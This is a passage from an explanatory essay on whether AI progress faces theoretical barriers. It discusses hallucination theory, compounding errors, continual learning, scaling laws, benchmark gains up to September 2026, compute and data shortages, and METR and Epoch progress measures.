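Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is how often it misclassifies a statement as valid or erroneous ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the probability threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because it trains the model to match the text. So if a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will write false ones.

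Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed table and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would have a large δ because it isn't built to match the training text. Post-training can move a language model in the same direction.

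"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the errors that remain after post-training largely to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model gets its best score by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With *t* at 90%, the deduction is nine points. For a model that is 80% sure, the expected score is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 for guessing and zero for abstaining, so it should abstain.

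Results of this kind also depend on what counts as a falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces anything absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new theorem. A limit on hallucination in that sense would be no reason to doubt that a machine can make discoveries.

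### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that *n* steps all succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

A system with a 1% chance of error at each step completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and it succeeds about 61% of the time. But a system that corrects a fixed share of its errors will still usually fail at long enough tasks, and at 5,000 steps the success rate is again 0.7%.

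The algebra of the exponential error-compounding argument is right, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption.

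If a system can recover from errors, its chance of being on track levels off instead of falling toward zero. Miranda suggests a model in which, at each step, a system on track has a chance *e* of slipping and a system off track has a chance *r* of recovering. After many steps, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With a 1% chance of slipping and a 10% chance of recovering, that is about 91%, however long the task lasts. Miranda proposes testing which curve fits real systems but reports no results. The answer probably varies by task, because an agent can undo some mistakes, such as a faulty line of code, but not others, such as an email sent in error.

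The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster at a few difficult points rather than being spread evenly. If they do, long outputs will do better than it predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If 45 tokens in a 500-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the answer is right about 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all 500 carried that risk. The paper calls its account a synthesis, and nobody had measured these error rates together on one benchmark.

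Clustering can also make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses a model that got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers, so a constant error rate would predict about 39% accuracy on the four-digit problems. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar sudden drops on repetitive tasks. Accuracy usually collapsed between 10 and 300 items, far below the roughly 100,000 tokens the models could take in.

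One cause is that models imitate their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to vary how many of the model's past answers were wrong. Models made more new errors when more of their past answers were wrong, and larger models had the same weakness.

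The decay that LeCun described was real in some models, but a known technique, having the model reason before answering, greatly reduced it. With this technique, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also find grounds for optimism in LeCun's formula, because an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can let a model complete tasks ten times as long. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693.

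Voting can raise reliability much further. If a model gets a step wrong once in a hundred tries, and its tries are independent, three tries in a row will all be wrong about once in a million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that applies this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, it takes more than a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent, sampled several answers, took a vote, and finished without an error. Sikka and Sikka had cited the same puzzle as evidence that reasoning models collapse on complex problems.

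Few jobs divide so neatly into small steps with one right answer each, and the developers gave the agents a strategy for choosing moves. Voting also works only if mistakes differ from one sample to the next. Arbuzov and colleagues note that voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, because every sample will make the same mistake. For long tasks, the important quantity is therefore the number of errors nobody catches, which the formula doesn't give.

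### Continual learning

The critics have no theorem to rely on, so they point to things people do easily and models do badly. Patel considers continual learning the most important of these. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone the way users teach a language model. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. That student has to play well from the notes alone, and no set of notes would be good enough.

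Patel finds that models improve within a session. After he rewrites a few bad paragraphs, the model's suggestions for the next one become useful, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code summarises long sessions so that it can continue them, but it often undid earlier improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

One possible solution is to change the weights after every session, but training a network on something new tends to damage what it already knows, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. SEAL, a 2025 system from MIT, reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them, and reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers later. Training on the passage alone let the model answer 33.5% of questions about it from memory, and training with SEAL's notes raised that to 47%. But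 as the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. This would be a serious problem in a job, where people have to keep their old skills as they learn new ones.

Patel does not expect anyone to solve this in one step. He compares it with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this ability could be powerful, and developers have been improving it since.

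### Generalising from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the main weakness of models is that they generalise far worse than people. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and has better judgement. Many people reply that evolution has already trained the human brain. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution had no time to prepare them for those.

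More computing power doesn't obviously close this gap. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10<sup>27</sup>. A model would then use about 3,000 times as much computation as a person and still learn less from each example. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that brains use a better method.

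A different design can help on narrow problems. In 2025 Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal released the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights, while many language models have hundreds of billions. It repeatedly revises its answer to puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The model solved about 45% of one set, ARC-AGI-1, and 8% of a harder one, after training on little except puzzles of this kind. Large language models have since scored much higher on both. The small model is evidence that a better design can greatly reduce the data needed, but it can only do the puzzles, so it isn't the general learner that Sutskever wants.

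### World models and learning from experience

LeCun thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan. In a discussion reported by The Decoder, he granted that they have superhuman knowledge in text form but said they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. He also objects that, while a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, no system can do this for every possible next frame of a video. He proposes that systems instead predict an abstract description of what comes next and ignore unpredictable detail, such as the movement of individual leaves.

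Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) tests this idea. It learned from over a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it could plan robot arm movements in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. This is impressive for so little robot data, but tasks like moving a cup are very short.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, disagreed with LeCun in the same discussion. He said language models solve Olympiad mathematics problems that were not in their training data, and that studies of their internal workings suggest the models develop ways of calculating that nobody programmed. Simple rules can produce complex abilities at sufficient scale, as they did in evolution. LeCun's objection matters less if the definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

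Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to learning from human text at all. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and has no goal against which to judge whether an action was right. Animals learn throughout their lives by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. Sutton thinks an intelligent machine must learn the same way and that starting from imitation is a dead end.

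For one stage of training in Absolute Zero, a 2025 project led by researchers at Tsinghua University, a model set itself programming problems, tried to solve them and ran the code to check its answers. It earned rewards for setting problems that were neither trivial nor impossible. Without any human-written problems at this stage, it did better on average at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of them. But it began as a language model that had already learned from human text, and it needed that start for the reason Douglas gives in his account of AlphaZero. The experiment supports Sutton's view that experience is a powerful way to learn, but counts against his view that imitation is a bad place to start.

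### Reliability and abstraction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are poor at abstraction. In one of his early experiments, a network trained to copy even numbers failed to copy odd ones. A person would have seen the rule "repeat what you are given" and applied it to any input. Marcus thinks language models still depend too much on resemblance to their training data, which makes them unreliable. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules.

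AlphaGeometry2, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a language model with a symbolic program. The language model suggests lines and points to add to a geometry problem, and the symbolic program works out what follows from them. Together they solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024. The symbolic program can check whether a proof is valid because geometry has exact rules, but nobody has written such rules for deciding which customer complaint is urgent.

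Early in 2025, Marcus also predicted in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that the year would bring only demonstrations of AI agents. He thought reliable agents probably would not arrive this decade except in narrow uses, because developers would have to solve hallucination first. By June, Patel was giving Claude Code a vague description and getting a working application about ten minutes later. Programming may count as a narrow use, but this was more than a demonstration. Programmers can find errors by running the code, so an agent can be useful for programming without the general solution to hallucination that Marcus thought necessary.

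### Whether known methods could fill the gaps

The main reply is that existing techniques can supply most of what the critics want. Greenblatt thinks that people learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning already does something similar. In his view, current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks a little ordinary training would fix the podcast-editing tasks that frustrated Patel, though nobody had built an easy-to-use product for doing so.

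A reader of Patel's December 2025 essay suggested that memory could be enough. Pre-training on varied text gave models common sense, so reinforcement learning on sufficiently varied tasks might give them a general ability to handle new situations. Such a model could take notes and reread them the next day, without ever changing its weights. Longer contexts would help, because the model could keep more of the original experience and rely less on summaries.

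The same reader proposed that a large group of agents could learn even if each one could not. The group would notice a skill it lacked, build a practice environment and train the next version of the model. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies it could collect that data sooner than a person could learn the skill. The reader gave winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

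Patel objects, as he did with the biologist's slides, that much of an ordinary job is specific to one workplace, so a thousand copies of a model working elsewhere learn nothing about it. He also thinks developers' spending counts against the optimists, because developers pay experts to prepare training for web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. But teaching a common program once may be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, so the disagreement is about the rest of the job.

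That part depends on how much a model can learn from notes. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a client's habit of paying two invoices with one transfer, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as an editor's sense of what will interest an audience. A fair test would be to give an agent with a good memory one unfamiliar job for six months, with no retraining, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If the agent kept pace, continual learning would not need a new idea. If it stopped improving after the first week however many notes it kept, Patel's case would be much stronger.

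## The case that no theoretical barrier stands in the way

Many people at the leading AI companies expect present methods, with ordinary improvements, to be enough for AGI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if scaling continued for one or two more years, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace to lead to AI systems that increasingly improve their successors.

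Both men work for companies that sell AI, so their confidence alone is weak evidence. But outsiders can examine much of what they rely on, including formulas for how much models improve with scale and scores on tests that models used to fail.

### What a hundred times more computing power buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted this formula to the results:

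$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with loss *L* typically gives the actual next token a probability of about *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>.

The first term, 1.69, is a floor on the error, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty whether the next word of an email is "Monday" or "Tuesday". The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text.

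Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For those numbers, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the text needs a hundred times as much. Its predicted loss is

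$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

Increasing computation a hundredfold halves the part of the loss above the floor, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The typical probability assigned to the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, compared with 18.5% at the floor. The next halving would take another hundredfold increase, which is a little over three years of growth if training computation keeps quadrupling each year, as it has recently.

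The exact numbers are less certain than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded its figures too much, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

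This gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model. The original formula predicts 1.81 for the larger model, which is slightly below the corrected floor, so no model could reach it under the corrected version. The two versions give much closer estimates of how much scale helps. In the corrected version, a hundred times the computation cuts the loss above the floor by 56%.

The practical advice from 2022 also still holds: developers who want the lowest loss for a given training budget should use about 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three ways of counting the weights in the original models, which differ by up to 15.2%, and found that the choice did not meaningfully change the formula or the ratio. Developers often use far more text than this because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run,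 as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Gains from pre-training are smooth but expensive, and Amodei told Patel that they were continuing in 2026. This is good evidence that the basic method does not suddenly stop working.

The formula cannot predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. *L* is an average over all tokens, and an ability such as finding a proof may depend on only a few of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses emergent abilities, which appear only once models reach a certain size, and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at a task. A developer could not have predicted either from the loss curve. A model at the loss floor could also retain nothing from a day's work, because predicting text does not require it to update its weights afterwards. The scaling law is therefore weak evidence against Patel's argument about continual learning.

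### Why Amodei expects broad training to fill the gaps

Amodei explained his main argument, which concerns generalisation, in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he had argued that clever new methods matter much less than people think, and that what matters is the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly. He told Patel he had seen very little since then that contradicted it.

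His example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician would by fitting a line.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming, and now train models on many other kinds of task. He says that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score. If he is right, developers who build practice environments for Excel are adding variety so that the model can eventually handle programs it has never seen, rather than teaching it every office skill separately. That would answer Patel's objection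 that nobody would pay for such environments if models were about to learn on the job. Patel pointed out, however, that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law comparable to the one for pre-training. Other companies have published curves for mathematics contests, but for the wider range of tasks Amodei was describing Anthropic's internal results.

Amodei thinks continual learning may not require a model to change its weights. A context of a million tokens holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks, and models learn well from what is in their context. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a coding agent can read it at the start of the job. Patel replied that programming is unusual because most of what an employee has to learn is already written in the code. Most of what a video editor knows about an audience is not written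 down.

They also disagreed about how far contexts can grow. Patel said contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed roughly in that range since, and that users find models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A model may do badly if its developer trains it on short contexts and then offers it with long ones, and long contexts use a lot of memory on the chips. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of a solution within one or two years.

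Amodei calls it a "genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words. He tentatively suggests that training a model is partly like evolution and partly like learning in one lifetime, since a model starts from random weights and a baby's brain does not. He guesses that the difference in data won't matter in practice. Sutskever had already rejected a similar explanation for mathematics and programming.

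He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to outside events, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Models might master everything that a computer can score and never fully learn these other tasks. That would count as a theoretical barrier if more training could not fix it, so even one of the most confident people in the industry put the chance of something like a barrier at about 5%.

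Amodei's later statements are more confident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. OpenAI similarly claims that agents do three days of work on its research for each day its researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would have little reason to propose them if he expected progress to stop by itself. Such warnings can also make a company's products sound more powerful, so they are better evidence of what Amodei believes than of whether he is right.

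### Tests of abilities that models seemed to lack

Researchers have built several tests around abilities that people have and models appeared not to have. Scores on three of the hardest rose very quickly:

| Test | Ability | Earlier best score | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
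| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set of problems |

All three of the September scores belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder of the two sets of grid puzzles that the Tiny Recursive Model attempted. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers should not help much. To make sure ordinary people could solve the puzzles, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, gave each one to between two and ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Models' scores rose in stages. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle. The best entry in the foundation's own competition, which favours cheap systems, scored 24% for $0.20. The 95.0% score comes from OpenAI's own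 table in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so it deserves a little more caution than a score ARC Prize has verified.

A high score on an ARC test shows that a system can infer rules about coloured grids, but not that it can infer what an unhappy customer wants, where the examples are messy and there may be no rule to find. The model may also not be solely responsible for the score. In March 2026, The Decoder described the first two ARC tests as effectively saturated and attributed this largely to the harnesses around the models. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the puzzles solved, but it makes the score harder to interpret as evidence that the model itself has learned to reason from few examples.

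ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize designed the games to reward learning on the spot and efficient exploration, and it keeps some of them hidden so that developers cannot train on them. People find them easy. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize analysed two newer models in May, and they did no better, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A smooth loss curve does not predict such a sudden rise after months near zero.

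GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the fair comparison with earlier models. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Better context management closed most of the remaining gap, which supports Amodei's view that engineering can do much of what critics expect from a new idea. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are short and the player can forget each one afterwards, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can keep improving for six months, as Patel's video editor has to. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

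Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of unpublished research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. In July 2025, the best score on the original 50 problems was about 5%. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all levels, Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

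The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, more than ten times the best model's score. The larger limitation is that somebody else chose the problems and knew that each had an answer. A mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth years of work, and no program can score that decision immediately. FrontierMath therefore tests the kind of task Amodei is most confident about, but not the kind he has doubts about.

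Optimists can fairly point out that critics have repeatedly named an ability that models lack, someone has built a test for it, and a model has passed within a year or two. This has happened without any publicly known break from the basic approach of pre-training, reinforcement learning and better harnesses. Each time, it would have been wrong to treat an early score as a sign of a barrier. The pattern is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to test. Developers can train models on similar tasks once a test is public, and both tests and reinforcement learning need answers that someone can score. Tests may therefore favour the abilities that present methods teach best. The philosopher Toby Ord argued similarly in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that benchmarks have become less representative since developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, because it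 mainly improves the skills that developers can check and care enough about to train.

### Shortages that could slow progress

People who see no theoretical barrier can still expect progress to slow down. They would blame a shortage of text, electricity, chips or money.

Text is the easiest to estimate. At 20 tokens per weight, the larger model in the example above needs 14 trillion tokens. A model trained with a hundred times as much computation would need 140 trillion, and another hundredfold increase would raise that to 1,400 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

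Running out of text would not stop progress at once. If *D* could never exceed 300 trillion, the third term in Hoffmann's formula could not fall below about 0.036, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Most of the gain from more text would already have happened, and larger models would continue to reduce the second term. The 0.036 figure is only a rough guide, because it applies the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. Developers can also pay experts to write new material or have models generate practice problems, as in Absolute Zero.

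Electricity and chips limit the size of a training run more directly. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity as the tightest limit and chip production next. That is about 200 times the 10<sup>27</sup> that Greenblatt expected the largest runs to reach soon, and enough by Hoffmann's formula to halve the loss above the floor once more. Both of Epoch's estimates predate most of the recent data-centre construction.

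Developers also need chips that can run a larger model for customers at a reasonable price. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that this need has limited model size more than training has. It predicts that the next big increase will come from Google and Anthropic in late 2026 or early 2027, when they have enough of Google's newer chips, and that there may not be enough Nvidia hardware for models of that size until about 2029. If so, chip delivery schedules alone could pause progress for a year or more.

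Money is a limit because developers have to order computing power a year or two before they know how much they can sell. Amodei gave Patel the example of a company that commits to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year, earns only $800 billion, and goes bankrupt even though its technology worked. Fortune (2026) quoted his warning that getting the timing slightly wrong could be "ruinous". A careful company will therefore buy less computing power than it could use.

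Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning turns extra computation into ability much less efficiently than pre-training did. Most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning, which the developer then has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Ord expects these costs to have a visible effect soon.

Reinforcement learning could still grow quickly at first because it began as a small part of the budget. Suppose a developer spends 10 units of computation on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 11 to 20, which is affordable, but doing so again raises it to 110. In February 2026 Ord thought that developers had about one cheap tenfold increase left and could probably manage one more after that, so he predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and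 "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His forecast is mainly about later years, so the rapid gains of 2026 do not refute it. He also warned that tests that ignore cost may hide a slowdown, because developers can keep raising scores by spending more on each answer.

Shortages of this kind slow progress gradually because developers have several ways to improve a model. Epoch AI has estimated that each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three, and chips deliver roughly 1.4 times as much computation per dollar. If spending on training stopped growing, these two trends would still multiply effective computation by about 4.2 a year, compared with about 12 when actual computation grows fourfold a year. If ability depends on the logarithm of effective computation, progress would continue at a little under 60% of its earlier speed. The true figure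 could be lower, because researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms, so a freeze on spending would slow that work too.

Developers can also raise these limits by spending more. A company that can't get enough electricity at one site can build its own generators or spread a training run over several sites, and one that lacks data can pay for more. These options make progress more expensive, so developers will choose them only while they expect the next model to earn back the cost.

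If shortages are the problem, progress should slow when growth in computation slows and pick up again when new power stations and chip factories open. A slowdown while computation was still growing fast would be much better evidence of a barrier. Deliberate delays will make shortages and barriers harder to tell apart. For example, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

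## Whether measured progress shows a ceiling

The main measures of AI ability had shown no slowdown by November 2026, although one of them could no longer measure the best models. These measures consist largely of tasks that a program can score, so they could miss a barrier in other kinds of work. AI companies have published records of their staff's work with agents, in which the agents fail far more often than benchmark scores suggest.

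### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was easy enough for a 2019 model and hard enough for a 2025 one, so METR combined three sets of software tasks, from steps that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. Human working time puts them all on one scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals with about five years' experience on average.

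METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out:

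$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR first reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58. Extrapolating the curve to a 95% success rate gives a horizon of about two minutes, though Marcus complains that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability can't be judged from a chart of 50% success.

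### Where the time horizon stops working

The 50% horizon has grown enormously. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
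| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (likely range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested before release, early 2026 | At least 16 hours (likely range 8.5 to 55) |

The ranges in the last two rows are so wide because the models failed few of the tasks. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. With so few, one lucky or unlucky result can move the estimate by many hours, so METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Its *February 2026 progress report* had already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

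The speed of the trend is also uncertain. Over 2019–2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days for the same models on the old tasks. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR later found that its fit had included an extra penalty term by mistake, and removing it cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

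None of this looks like a ceiling, but the chart could not currently show one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Ord expects slowing for a similar reason. METR would need much longer tasks to test these predictions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this limit by combining many benchmarks. It gives every model an ability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best fit all the results. When models master one benchmark, harder ones still separate them. No model has taken every benchmark, but the method works because different models have taken some of the same ones. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better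 uncertainty estimates.

The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. OpenAI's internal version of the index, which can include its unreleased models, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

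A point on the index has no natural meaning, but Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or about one every four months. By this rule, a straight line on the index means the time horizon is growing exponentially.

A single score can hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. An ability that had stopped improving would barely slow the index if it affected only one or two benchmarks, and would not slow it at all if no benchmark tested it.

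### METR's investigation of Anthropic

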